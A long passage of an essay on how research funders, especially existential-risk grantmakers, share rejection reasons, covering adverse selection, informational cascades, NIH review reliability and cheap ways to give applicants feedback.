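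Yellow is right that privacy does not make a claim fairer. But publishing the claim and saying nothing are both poor options for a grantmaker who is 70% sure the data was faked. If the grantmaker says nothing, the next funder may pay for more faked data. A private warning would at least prompt the next funder to ask for the original data, which might also clear the applicant.

### Choosing from what is left

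Suppose 100 projects apply to a funder and 20 of them are good. The funder accepts 80% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones, so it makes 24 grants, 16 of them to good projects. The remaining 76 projects, 4 good and 72 bad, apply to a second, equally accurate funder. It accepts about 3 of the good ones and 7 of the bad ones. Only 31% of its grants go to good projects, compared with 67% for the first funder.

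The example assumes that the first funder saw every project and had enough money for all those it liked, that both funders want the same things, and that no project improves between applications. It also assumes that the funders make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because an applicant who writes badly will probably put off both. If both funders relied on exactly the same signs, the second would reject all 76, including the 4 good ones.

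Whether 31% is too low depends on how much a good project is worth. Suppose all grants cost the same and bad projects achieve nothing. If a good project is worth three times its cost, the first funder gets $2 of value for every dollar it spends, while the second gets 92 cents and would do better to keep the money. But if a good project is worth ten times its cost, the second funder gets about $3.08 per dollar and should make the grants, even though most of them will fail.

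Austin Chen of Manifund thought the second situation was closer to the truth. He compared this kind of grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where finding one Facebook pays for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the investment, while a grant to someone combative and unconvincing could do harm. Chen accepted this and said the result depended on the numbers. If 100 projects include one worth 1,000 points, four that each do 100 points of damage and 95 that do nothing, funding them all produces a net gain of 600. If instead two are worth 1,000 points and three each do 1,000 points of damage, funding them all produces a net loss of 1,000, so careful screening matters much more. Chen suspected that the best projects do more good than the worst do harm, and that they often look unimpressive at first. He gave the example of his earlier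 company, Manifold, which the start-up programme Y Combinator had turned down and Scott Alexander had funded. But a donor can't infer from one success how many other rejected projects were as good.

So far, the second funder has not known why the first one said no. Niki Kotsenko, a commenter on Zhang's post, pointed out that a rejection can be strong evidence against a project or no evidence at all. Other funders should worry if the first one thought badly of the applicant, but not if it liked the project and had run out of money.

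Suppose the first funder rejected 10 of the 76 projects because they were outside its scope and the other 66 on their merits. Suppose also that the 10 are as good on average as the original 100. The next table shows what happens when the second funder assesses each group with its usual accuracy.

| Projects assessed | Good | Bad | Grants | Grants to good projects | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
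| All 100, by the first funder | 20 | 80 | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| All 76 rejections, by the second funder | 4 | 72 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 31% |
| The 10 outside the first funder's scope | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 67% |
| The 66 rejected on their merits | 2 | 64 | 8 | 1.6 | 20% |

If the second funder knows which projects were merely out of scope, it can treat them like new applications and do as well with them as the first funder did with the whole pool. If good projects are worth three times their cost, it should not fund the other 66 unless it can learn something the first funder didn't know.

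"A reference raised concerns" helps in a different way, because the second funder then knows what to investigate. If a former manager complained about missed deadlines, for example, the second funder can ask two other colleagues about deadlines and may learn that the manager kept changing the assignment. If the first funder shares only its rejection, the second has to repeat the whole assessment without knowing which part deserves extra care.

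These labels work only if funders use them honestly. "Outside our scope" is a polite way to reject someone whose competence the funder doubts. If the first funder also used that label for ten bad projects it had rejected on their merits, the group would contain 2 good and 18 bad projects, and the second funder's success rate with the group would fall from 67% to 47%.

### How one mistaken rejection spreads

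A donor who learns about adverse selection may decide to avoid anything that others have turned down. This can be reasonable for each donor and still be bad for the field.

In the earlier case where good projects are worth three times their cost, a funder needs at least a one-in-three chance that a project is good. If the second funder knows that the first declined a project, but not why, the project has only a 31% chance of being good even when the second funder's own grantmakers like it. The second funder should therefore decline whatever its grantmakers think. A third funder sees two rejections, but the second adds no information because it would have happened either way. The third funder is therefore in the same position as the second and declines too, as does every funder after it, so the 4 good projects that the first funder mistakenly declined never get funded. Economists call this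 an informational cascade.

The funders could avoid this by sharing their opinions as well as their decisions. Suppose the second funder had told the third that its own grantmakers liked the project and that it had declined only because of the earlier rejection. If the third funder also liked the project, the chance that it was good would be 78%, and the third funder should pay for it.

The best evidence on sharing reasons comes from organ transplants. *The Sound of Silence* studies the US waiting list for kidneys, where patients decide one after another whether to accept a particular organ. Patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse too, so kidneys were poorly used despite the shortage. In simulations based on this behaviour, kidneys were better used when patients knew the concerns behind earlier refusals. A patient may turn down a kidney for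 a reason that doesn't matter to the next patient, much as a funder may turn down a project for being out of scope. But the study can't settle how much funders should reveal about people, whose reputations can be harmed.

Copying also makes rejections look like stronger evidence than they are. If three funders with the accuracy in the example independently reject a project, the chance that it is good is about 1 in 365. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 1 in 19. A fourth funder who mistakes the copies for separate judgements will be far too pessimistic about the project. Something similar happened to AI Safety Camp when the same person assessed it for two funds.

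That kind of overlap is still common. According to Manifund, the 15 evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons by November 2026 included Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Mowshowitz evaluates for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant who gets nothing from several of these funders may have been turned down repeatedly by the same few people.

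Complete independence also makes bad projects more likely to be funded. If three equally accurate funders judge every project separately, the chance that all of them reject a good project is only 0.8%, compared with 20% if they all follow the first. But the chance that at least one of them funds a bad project rises from 10% to 27%. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides because any one of several people can go ahead alone. The added risk matters little if a bad project merely wastes $20,000, but it matters a lot if the project involves dangerous information or sends someone unsuitable to talk to politicians.

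Funders disagree about which error is now worse. Mowshowitz thinks large regranting organisations are too conservative, worry about negative selection and make the same mistakes as each other. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* says the unilateralist's curse may be a point in favour of ordinary foundations, but accepts that bureaucracies tend towards a single viewpoint and that funding the best projects from several perspectives is generally good.

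Michael Dickens, a commenter on Zhang's post, suggested as a rule of thumb that a donor should defer more in a field where most people investigate for themselves, and investigate more where most people defer. Kotsenko recalled a 1980 paper in which the economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued that if market prices already contained everything anyone knew, nobody would pay to find out more. Similarly, if every funder could copy the last one, nobody would look for a scientist who could tell whether the academic's research was new.

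### What funders tell one another

Scott Alexander asked under Zhang's post why grantmakers had no private channel to ask for opinions about an applicant. Zhang replied that he was working on something similar for the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Manifund and a few others. Parikh added that the Long-Term Future Fund and one Open Philanthropy team had been exchanging information semi-systematically for about a year. Data protection and the sensitivity of the information made this hard for most applications.

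Time was another obstacle. Chen thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000 but not for smaller ones, because they interrupted everyone and left the applicant waiting for the slowest reply. Manifund had consulted other funders on two of the about 20 grants it had made by then. Checking is easier for a funder that decides in rounds, because it can ask other funders for warnings about 40 applicants at once instead of interrupting them for each one, as a funder that decides continuously must.

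Zhang also described what he thought funders should tell each other. He would mention earlier grants to the applicant, unless the funder had promised to keep them anonymous, and give his opinion of work that the other funder could not see. He would not share that a proposal had missed his own fund's bar, or his opinion of public work in a field the other funder knew well. He would also keep private anything he was told in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had stopped someone from finishing a project.

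This mostly leaves other funders to assess for themselves whatever they can, which limits copying. The exceptions are harder to defend. If a source had not agreed to let Zhang repeat their comments about an applicant's character, he would still share his conclusion from them. The next funder would then receive a serious warning that it could not check and the applicant could not answer. Keeping the family tragedy secret can also hurt the applicant if the next funder hears that the project never appeared but not why.

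Zhang and another commenter, Tiresias, disagreed about whether funders should share expert opinions. Tiresias thought each funder should find its own expert. Zhang wanted to pass on what he had heard because he doubted that other funders would have the time or skill to find out for themselves. Both have a point, but if six funders rely on one acquaintance's opinion, only one expert has judged the work. Zhang could have told the others to check whether the academic's work was new and let them choose whom to ask.

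Funders share much more with one another in 2026. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can read one another's comments, and staff have imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. New funders can therefore see a project alongside other people's opinions of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund remains more isolated. *SFF is very suboptimal* complains that its recommenders cannot really coordinate with other funders, and suggests that the fund may not be set up to deal with adverse selection.

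Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund, has started asking outsiders about risky grants. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how the company asked nine organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each could answer positively, answer negatively or abstain, and could add comments. Recommenders usually see how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only the company's staff and the donors see who said what. This protects organisations that want to speak freely, and five of the nine have not agreed to be named publicly. But it gives recommenders something close to a shared "no", because they see how many organisations objected but not why.

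The company can also refuse to handle a grant that the recommenders support. According to Manifund, its chief executive acknowledged that this had happened to some applications in 2026. A donor who doesn't find a project in the published list might assume that the recommenders disliked it, even though they wanted to fund it.

Funders occasionally give a public reason. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher because of public statements that the fund found objectionable. Other donors can read the statements and decide whether they agree. The fund could explain its decision without exposing a source, which it could not have done if the objection had come from a former colleague.

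Funders can share their interest in a project as well as their doubts about it. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* concerns grants for research on AI systems that accept correction from people. The grantmaker spends the most time on applications that might be either very promising or attempts to trick him. If he still can't tell, he probably won't fund them, but he may point them out to people with better judgement. A donor who heard only about the rejection wouldn't know that he found the project interesting.

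grantmaking.ai wants to put more of this information in one place. Applicants can add their progress with other funders to their profiles, and reviewers can explain which projects they like. When *We're building grantmaking.ai* appeared in April 2026, the team had not decided how to handle negative comments. One option was to show them only to verified funders, which would protect applicants from public embarrassment but leave them unable to correct mistakes.

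### Answering a concern nobody has mentioned

An applicant who suspects that funders are passing around a false or outdated concern can start by asking a grantmaker, "Is there anything you would tell another funder about me that you have not told me?" This is harder to evade than "Why did you reject me?", which invites a form reply, and the grantmaker can answer yes or no without naming a source. One of Zhang's readers was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling one another things that they were not willing to tell the applicant. Zhang called this helpful feedback but did not promise to follow it.

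Applicants can also answer the most likely concerns without knowing which one applies, using Zhang's cases as a guide. A previous grantee can list what came of each grant, including the failures, and explain any project that never appeared. Someone who claims to have a new idea can describe the closest existing work and name two people in the field who understand the difference. An applicant whose work could be mistaken for research that makes AI more capable can explain how it differs. If an illness or a death in the family interrupted a project, the applicant may be the only person free to say so.

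It usually helps to mention earlier rejections too. Some application forms ask about them, and in such a small field the new funder may hear anyway. The same reader of Zhang's post had sometimes told funders where else they had applied, what feedback they had received and which parts they disagreed with. In the worked example, if an applicant can show that the first funder rejected them only on scope, the second funder's estimate of the chance that the project is good rises from 1 in 19 to 1 in 5 before they assess it. An applicant with a form rejection can't show this, so the second funder may spend hours looking for a reason that the first could have given in a few minutes, or may turn down a good project.

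A true concern may be out of date, as when someone who missed deadlines in 2023 has finished three projects since. The applicant can send a short update to the funders who turned them down, even without a new request for money, and ask them to keep it with the old assessment. The applicant can also ask a new funder to raise any concerns with them before deciding. This won't work for confidential complaints, but it will catch simple errors, such as a funder confusing two people or not knowing that a late report has come out.

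In Britain and the European Union, people also have a legal right to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which can include written opinions. The organisation may withhold material that would identify a referee, and a request that sounds like the start of a legal dispute could damage the relationship. A request makes most sense for an applicant who has good reason to think a specific false claim is circulating and has already asked politely.

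Rumours about an applicant's character are the hardest to answer. Denying one in public will spread it, and the applicant may not know exactly what to deny. A former colleague whom the funder trusts can sometimes ask what the problem is and give a first-hand account. Drescher's example was a rumour that someone was a drug addict, which a long-term flatmate could correct. An applicant without friends in the field will find it much harder to get anyone to ask the funder.

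## Public science funders and foundations that return reasons

When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turns down a research proposal, it sends the applicant the reviewers' assessments. It does this for tens of thousands of proposals a year, including the weakest. Researchers have used reviews from NIH and other science funders to measure how often reviewers agree, which affects how seriously any applicant should take a funder's reasons.

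### What NIH sends back

NIH assigns each application to a panel of scientists, at least three of whom write critiques before the panel meets. As NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains, each critique covers strengths and weaknesses and comes with a score from 1, the best, to 9. The panel normally discusses only the better half of its applications. Every member then scores each application discussed, and NIH averages the scores. The applicant receives a "summary statement" with the critiques and the scores their writers gave on particular criteria. If the panel discussed the application, the statement also gives the overall score and summarises the discussion. According to NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, applicants get the score within three working days of the meeting and the summary statement within about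 a month.

Applicants have received slightly less feedback since late 2025, when a lapse in government funding made NIH miss many review meetings. Panels now discuss only about a third of applications and divide the rest into "competitive but not discussed" and "not competitive and not discussed". NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps these rules for the January 2027 round. It also replaces the summary of the discussion with one sentence on how much the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score. Every applicant still gets three critiques. For applicants in the middle third, NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) suggests asking staff how likely funding is and whether to resubmit.

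The summary statement explains the score, but not always the rejection. Staff at NIH's institutes weigh the reviews against their budgets and priorities before leaders decide what to fund, and the critiques do not cover this step. NIH (2026) reports that the success rate for its standard research grant, the R01, and equivalent grants fell from 21.6% in 2023 to 13.0% in 2025. One likely cause is that NIH paid for more years of each grant in advance, which left less money for new ones. DrugMonkey, a blogger who has served on an NIH panel, writes in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that virtually everything in the best 4% got funded in 2025, compared with roughly the best 9% in earlier years. A researcher ranked in the best 7% could therefore get three enthusiastic reviews but no grant, and would have to ask the staff why.

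### Trying again

According to NIH's *2.4.4 disposition of applications*, an unsuccessful applicant can submit one revised application within 37 months of the original deadline. The revision includes a one-page introduction in which the applicant can respond to the reviewers. If the revision also fails, the applicant can submit the same idea as a new application. Vence reports in *New Resubmission Policy at NIH* that NIH introduced this last option in 2014 and does not require applicants who use it to respond to the earlier reviews.

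Revised applications do much better than new ones. In 2015, 13.1% of new R01 applications succeeded, compared with 33.5% of resubmissions, according to NIH figures that Boise State University (2016) reposted. But people who resubmit are a selected group, because the first reviews have shown them how close they were to being funded. Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan (2021), in *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications*, followed 11,808 medical-school researchers whose first R01 application failed and who later applied to NIH again. Of those whose application the panel had discussed, 81% resubmitted it, compared with only 41% of the others.

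### Whether reviewers agree

The best-known experiment on NIH review suggests that the result depends heavily on who reads the proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned the number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers could list equally many faults in a proposal and still disagree about its quality.

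*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), an earlier analysis of mock NIH panels by the same team, measured how discussion affected agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Before the meetings, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised it to 0.67 within each of the four panels, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members had persuaded one another, but a different panel was no more likely to reach the same conclusion, so an applicant who hears that "the panel agreed" has learned less than it seems.

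The main objection to Pier's experiment is that NIH had already funded all 25 applications, some of them after a revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that reviewers can hardly agree on which proposals are better if all of them are good. Pier and colleagues estimated a reliability of zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues analyzed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two thirds or so of these applications, the estimate fell to zero.

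Pier's result therefore does not show that NIH review is arbitrary. It does apply to choices among good proposals, which matter most to strong applicants and which a funder with a 13% success rate has to make. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers might make these choices better if NIH asked them to compare only the best proposals, instead of scoring every proposal against the full range.

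The most recent large study is *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). It analyses about two thirds of the 134,991 reviews collected from a government funder, two foundations and a charity in Norway. The results are close to Erosheva's.

| Proposals | Source | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 that NIH had funded | Pier and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
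| 2,076 to NIH, of every quality | Erosheva and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.61, with 3 reviews |
| 1,050 to the Norwegian Cancer Society | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.65, with 4.7 |
| 297 to the Kavli Trust | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.61, with 4.5 |
| 21,627 to the Norwegian Research Council | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.50, with 3.5 |
| 1,716 to the Foundation Dam | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.50, with 4.6 |

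If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 "good". Reaching that level would take 6 reviewers per proposal at NIH, 8 at the Cancer Society and 14 at the Foundation Dam. Few funders can afford that many.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that lasting differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing the harshest reviewers would not reduce it much. Most of the variation came from how a particular reviewer responded to a particular proposal. Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more points that informed people can dispute, or because they got the hardest proposals. Reviewers assigned to read in depth disagreed about 6% less.

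Reviewers can also agree fairly closely when reliability is low. The Foundation Dam has the lowest reliability in the table, but its reviewers' scores were on average only about half a point from their shared mean on a seven-point scale, the closest of the four. Most of its proposals got similar scores, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between proposals. This may be why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and networks, where scores were generally high.

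Reviewers agree most about which proposals should not get money. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a weak application was fundable 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 33% to 35% for the top-scoring ones. Their scores for weak applications were further apart, but both scores usually missed the funding cutoff. NIH panels' choices about which applications to discuss also seem fairly stable. *NIH Looks at Outcomes of Resubmitted Applications* (Fera, 2017) describes an NIH analysis of 15,009 R01 applications that researchers later revised. Of those that a panel discussed the first time, almost 90% were discussed again after revision.

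### How far to trust a critique

An applicant can use these numbers to judge roughly how much weight to put on one person's opinion. Suppose an NIH reviewer scores a proposal one standard deviation worse than average, which puts it behind about five in six of the others. With a correlation of 0.34, the best guess is that a second reviewer will score it only a third of a standard deviation worse than average. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, there is a 36% chance that the second reviewer will put it in the better half.

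Reliability measures agreement on scores, but reviewers who give similar scores may have different reasons. An applicant with three critiques can compare them. If all three reviewers say that the sample is too small, the next panel will probably say so too. If only one does, and another praises the design, the applicant may do better to explain the sample size than to change it. A single reason from a small fund doesn't show whether others agreed, even if several people discussed the application before someone wrote the email. Applicants would overreact less if the fund said how many people shared the concern.

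Low agreement among reviewers makes a critique less useful as advice, but it also gives the funder a reason to show it to the applicant. If another reviewer might have reached a different verdict, someone should check what the verdict was based on, and the applicant knows the proposal best. The applicant can't settle a difference of taste, but can correct a factual error, such as a claim that the proposal lacks a control group when it describes one.

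### NIH's plan to hide its scores

NIH has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. In August 2026 it proposed to stop telling applicants, and even its own program staff, the overall score and percentile. They would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the best 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". Applicants would still receive the critiques, the scores on individual criteria and the summary of any discussion. NIH argues that scores cannot separate similar proposals precisely and that staff rely on them too much.

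The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that reviewers would still produce scores and NIH would still calculate them, but nobody who needed the scores could see them. It would also become harder to tell when officials had overruled the reviewers. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, complained that "competitive" would cover both proposals that had narrowly missed funding and proposals that needed a complete redesign. At current success rates, though, most near misses would be in the group above, "most competitive". If NIH funded 13 of every 100 applications, all from the best 25, it would tell 12 rejected applicants that they were "most competitive". This would encourage them, but the applicant ranked 14th could not tell that they had done better than the one ranked 25th.

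The imprecision of scores is a weak reason to hide them from applicants, since funders can publish them with a margin of error. Even under the new rules, NIH would still tell a rejected applicant more than almost any existential-risk funder does.

Marcum wants NIH to publish the scores of all applications, funded or not. He also supports a central marketplace where foundations and other agencies could find highly rated proposals that NIH had no money for. Publishing scores would reduce adverse selection, because other funders could see which projects reviewers had liked. It would also make every poor score public, which could deter the same kind of nervous applicants that existential-risk funders worry about discouraging.

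### Whether returned reviews help

The gap between 13.1% and 33.5% looks like strong evidence that reviews improve proposals, though some of it could come from better applicants choosing to resubmit. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose that every resubmitted proposal was unchanged, that NIH funded the best 13.1% by score each time, and that two panels' scores for a proposal had a correlation of 0.61. Unfunded proposals from the better half would then succeed about 16% of the time, and those from the worse half about 3%. With the resubmission rates that Doyle and colleagues found, about 11% of all resubmissions would succeed. Even proposals that had just missed funding would succeed only 29% of the time.

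Selection by score alone therefore cannot produce a success rate of 33.5%. Revision probably helps, though reviewers may also reward applicants for responding to feedback, whether or not the science is better. Some applicants know more about their chances than can be inferred from their scores, for example because a staff member encouraged them to reapply. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as in applicants' experience.

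Doyle and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by matching people who resubmitted with similar people who sent NIH a new application instead. They matched on up to 20 characteristics, including the original score where there was one. If the panel had discussed the first application, people who resubmitted had 4.17 times the odds of winning any R01 within three years. If it had not, they had 2.81 times the odds. In a typical matched group, this means a chance of about 67% rather than 33% for discussed applications, and 46% rather than 23% for the rest. The researchers estimate that a hidden factor could explain the result away only if it more than doubled the odds of resubmitting and almost perfectly predicted success.

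Even so, the comparison favours resubmission. Everyone who resubmitted was asking for an R01 again, while a new application could be for a smaller kind of grant that did not count as a success. Anyone who did both counted as having resubmitted. The study also left out people who never applied to NIH again, who may have been the most discouraged by their reviews. Most importantly for other funders, both groups had received reviews, so the study is better evidence on whether to persist with a proposal than on whether feedback improves it.

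A direct test would send reviews to a random subset of rejected applicants and compare their later outcomes with those of the rest. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomised trial of feedback, but to reviewers, not applicants. A fund that now sends form rejections could run this test more easily than NIH, because it would be giving reasons to half its rejected applicants, while NIH would have to withhold them.

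There is better evidence that a narrow rejection can damage a career. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt. The study compared applicants with almost identical review scores, just above and just below a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. This was partly because the losers were less likely to apply again, and better research done with the first grant did not seem to explain the gap. Telling applicants that they nearly succeeded might keep more of them applying, although the study did not test this.

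### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise weak proposals but not rank the good ones, a funder could choose among the good ones by lottery. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), a university press release about Pier's experiment, describes a lottery of this kind, in which reviewers would first remove the weaker proposals.

The funder could then give everyone an accurate explanation with very little work. It would only need to tell applicants who lost the draw that their proposals had passed review but weren't drawn. If a third of applications pass and the funder can pay for 13% of the total, each one in the draw has a 39% chance, and 23% of applicants who enter three such draws will lose all three. They would have no reason to change their plans, and other funders would have no reason to think less of them. Reviewers would need to write reasons only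 for the proposals they removed, which are the ones they are most likely to agree on.

A lottery works badly if assessors can identify the best projects. Suppose ten projects pass review, one worth 10 units and the others worth 1 each, and a funder can afford four. A grantmaker who recognises the best project can fund it and any three others, for a total of 13 units. A lottery would yield 7.6 on average, about two fifths less. Linch Zhang thinks grantmakers can often see such differences in advance, so he would have good reason to reject a lottery. The NIH evidence counts somewhat against this view, but existential-risk projects may differ more in value than the best medical research proposals do.

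### More applications, many of them written with AI

NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round even before the small-business deadlines, exceeding the previous record of 33,640 for the May 2026 round. NIH gives the unprecedented number of applications as its reason for discussing fewer of them and shortening the summaries, so applicants are getting less explanation. AI probably accounts for some of the increase, since it makes proposals much quicker to write. DrugMonkey also points to well-reviewed proposals from 2025 that were submitted again after failing to get funding, and nobody has separated the two effects.

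Trattner and LaRosa of the University of Bergen argue that, because of AI, reviewers can also learn less about an applicant from polished writing, so panels may rely more on early results, established partners and past delivery. Researchers usually need money to acquire these, so panels may keep funding previous grantees. Trattner and LaRosa give the example of a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers but has no dataset to start from. A reviewer could fairly write "no preliminary data", but the applicant could not fix that by improving the writing. They propose small preparation grants for such cases, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would remove.

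Funders could use AI to read applications too, but disagreement among human reviewers makes it hard to tell how well the AI is doing. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that correlations between reviewers often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, which limits how closely any other method can match their scores. At a reliability of 0.34, even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.58 (the square root of 0.34) with a single reviewer's scores. A model's scores may therefore be right even when they often differ from a grantmaker's, and a perfect match would reproduce the grantmaker's mistakes.

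### What carries over to small funds

The amount of feedback NIH writes on each application is not a realistic standard for existential-risk funders. NIH (2026) reports that more than 31,000 volunteers reviewed applications in the 2025 financial year. At three critiques per application, the May 2026 round alone would have needed about 100,000 critiques. Under the same rule, the Long-Term Future Fund's few part-time managers would have had to write more than 2,700 in 2023. Existential-risk funders could recruit outside reviewers, but anyone qualified to review these projects may also be an applicant or a candidate for the scarce grantmaking jobs.

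Small funds could more easily copy NIH's practice of having reviewers write critiques before the decision. The panel needs the critiques anyway, and reviewers know that the applicant will read them, so sending them out takes little extra work. A fund that screens proposals without taking notes has nothing similar to send, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders write their notes for colleagues and donors. A small fund with, say, five managers also can't offer reviewers much anonymity, since an applicant who knows them could often guess who wrote the harshest criticism.

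The findings on agreement probably apply to small funds too. A single review was about as reliable at the Kavli Trust, which used only 12 reviewers, as at the Norwegian Research Council, which used thousands. Existential-risk funds also receive some hopeless applications, which makes it easier for assessors to agree across all applications. Near the funding bar, assessors may agree no more than NIH reviewers do, and perhaps less, because their field has fewer settled methods. A fund can therefore be fairly confident when it tells an applicant "well below our bar", but should be more careful about explaining why one good project beat another.

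The success of NIH resubmissions is a poor guide to how resubmissions would fare at a small fund. Doyle's applicants had medical-school posts, and many could wait months for another decision, which someone who needs a grant to pay next spring's rent often can't do. NIH applicants also revise a research plan, while Zhang says existential-risk funders reject people mostly because of doubts about the applicant, which a new plan would not remove. The NIH figures also don't refute his claim that short feedback rarely improves plans, because NIH applicants get three full critiques.

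NIH spends public money ($48.5 billion in the 2025 financial year), so the Society for Neuroscience could argue that Congress and the public have a right to see when officials depart from scientific advice. That argument does not apply to a private fund, because it answers mainly to its donors.

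## Proposals for feedback at low cost

David Kristoffersson, who has hired people for a small AI safety and governance group, accepts that funders can't write individually to everyone they turn down. He suggests they share statistics instead. Grantmakers would keep a score chart, with a number or a yes-or-no mark for each thing that helped or hurt an application, and the fund would publish the totals. He has sent the idea directly to one funder.

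### Counting the reasons

Kristoffersson illustrates his proposal with made-up examples. A fund might report that 30% of applications did not pursue its AI safety objectives, that it would fund another 20% if it had more money, and that it would look more closely at 40%. It could also report how many proposals were too hard to understand. Donors would learn from the 20% figure how much good work lacked funding. Fictionalised lists such as *The Grant Decision Boundary* describe what a near miss looks like, but not how many there are.

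The table below is for an imaginary fund that received 400 applications and recorded one main reason for each rejection. "Below the bar" means the grantmakers liked the project but did not have enough money for it.

| Project type | Applications | Screening: out of scope | Screening: unclear | Full assessment: weak plan | Full assessment: doubts about applicant | Full assessment: below the bar | Funded |
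|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 180 | 36 | 30 | 34 | 26 | 18 | 36 |
| Policy research | 90 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Training and events | 122 | 30 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 22 |
| Documentary films | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 88 | 63 | 73 | 59 | 40 | 77 |

The table is much more useful to applicants who also know how far their proposals got. A technical researcher with a form rejection can see from it that 18 of the 144 rejected technical proposals, or one in eight, were good enough to fund if the grantmakers had had more money. If the rejection also says that she passed the screening, her chance of being one of the 18 rises to 23%, with a 44% chance that the grantmakers disliked her plan and a 33% chance that they had doubts about her.

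Small categories, such as films, can mislead readers and reveal too much about individual applicants. The fund supported one of the eight films, compared with one in five technical projects. Even if every film had a one-in-five chance, the fund would support one or none of them half the time, but film-makers might conclude that it dislikes films. The table also shows that four films failed at full assessment. A film-maker who knows that her own problem was the plan can work out that the fund had doubts about the people behind the other three. Leaving out the row would not help, because readers could recover it by subtracting the other rows from the totals. The fund should combine films with a larger group, such as training and events.

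Choosing a label takes perhaps 20 seconds while the decision is fresh, so labeling all 323 rejections would take less than two hours. The labels have to mean the same thing to every grantmaker, though. Applicants can also misread accurate figures. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) says the average applicant to MATS scores 540 out of 600 on its coding test. Someone with 500 might give up after seeing that average, but yeedrag knows people who got in with 500 or even 480, and says most people with a perfect score get rejected.

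Kristoffersson also proposes letting applicants request some of their scores by email and get an automatic reply. This would give them individual feedback for almost no extra work, but a score such as "2 out of 5 for the team" is unpleasant to receive without an explanation. Grantmakers might also score more generously if they knew applicants could see the scores, which would make the scores less useful for decisions.

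He expects some people to game the criteria, but says that if the criteria are good, chasing them will improve both applications and projects. That works better for criteria such as having run a pilot study, which applicants can meet only by doing the work. If they hear instead that their theory of change was weak, they can get a language model to write a better one in a minute without changing the project.

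### One message for everybody

A fund that does not keep scores can still describe the strengths and weaknesses it saw across applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, could not comment on each outline proposal for a pilot scheme because it received too many. UKRI's *Generalised feedback on CRCRM Outline Stage applications* (2024) summarises what the chairs of its assessment panels noticed in strong and weak proposals, and warns that not every point will apply to every application.

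*Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)* (gergo, 2026) describes a similar approach by a hiring manager in AI safety, who sent an email explaining what the strongest candidates for a director's job tended to have and why others did not progress. Some had impressive careers but no experience of building up the AI safety field, for example, while others were more interested in AI ethics than in catastrophic risk. Several candidates said they appreciated the email.

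Such an email takes perhaps an hour to write, regardless of how many people receive it. A candidate whose whole career was in AI ethics could probably recognise the reason for their rejection, but someone with a mixed background could not. The list of strengths also included attending several effective altruism conferences. gergo thinks these are the best places to meet people in AI safety, but admits that this is not ideal for the field. A rejected candidate who read this list could easily spend a year's travel budget on conferences when the problem was a lack of work experience.

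### Why internal notes are hard to forward

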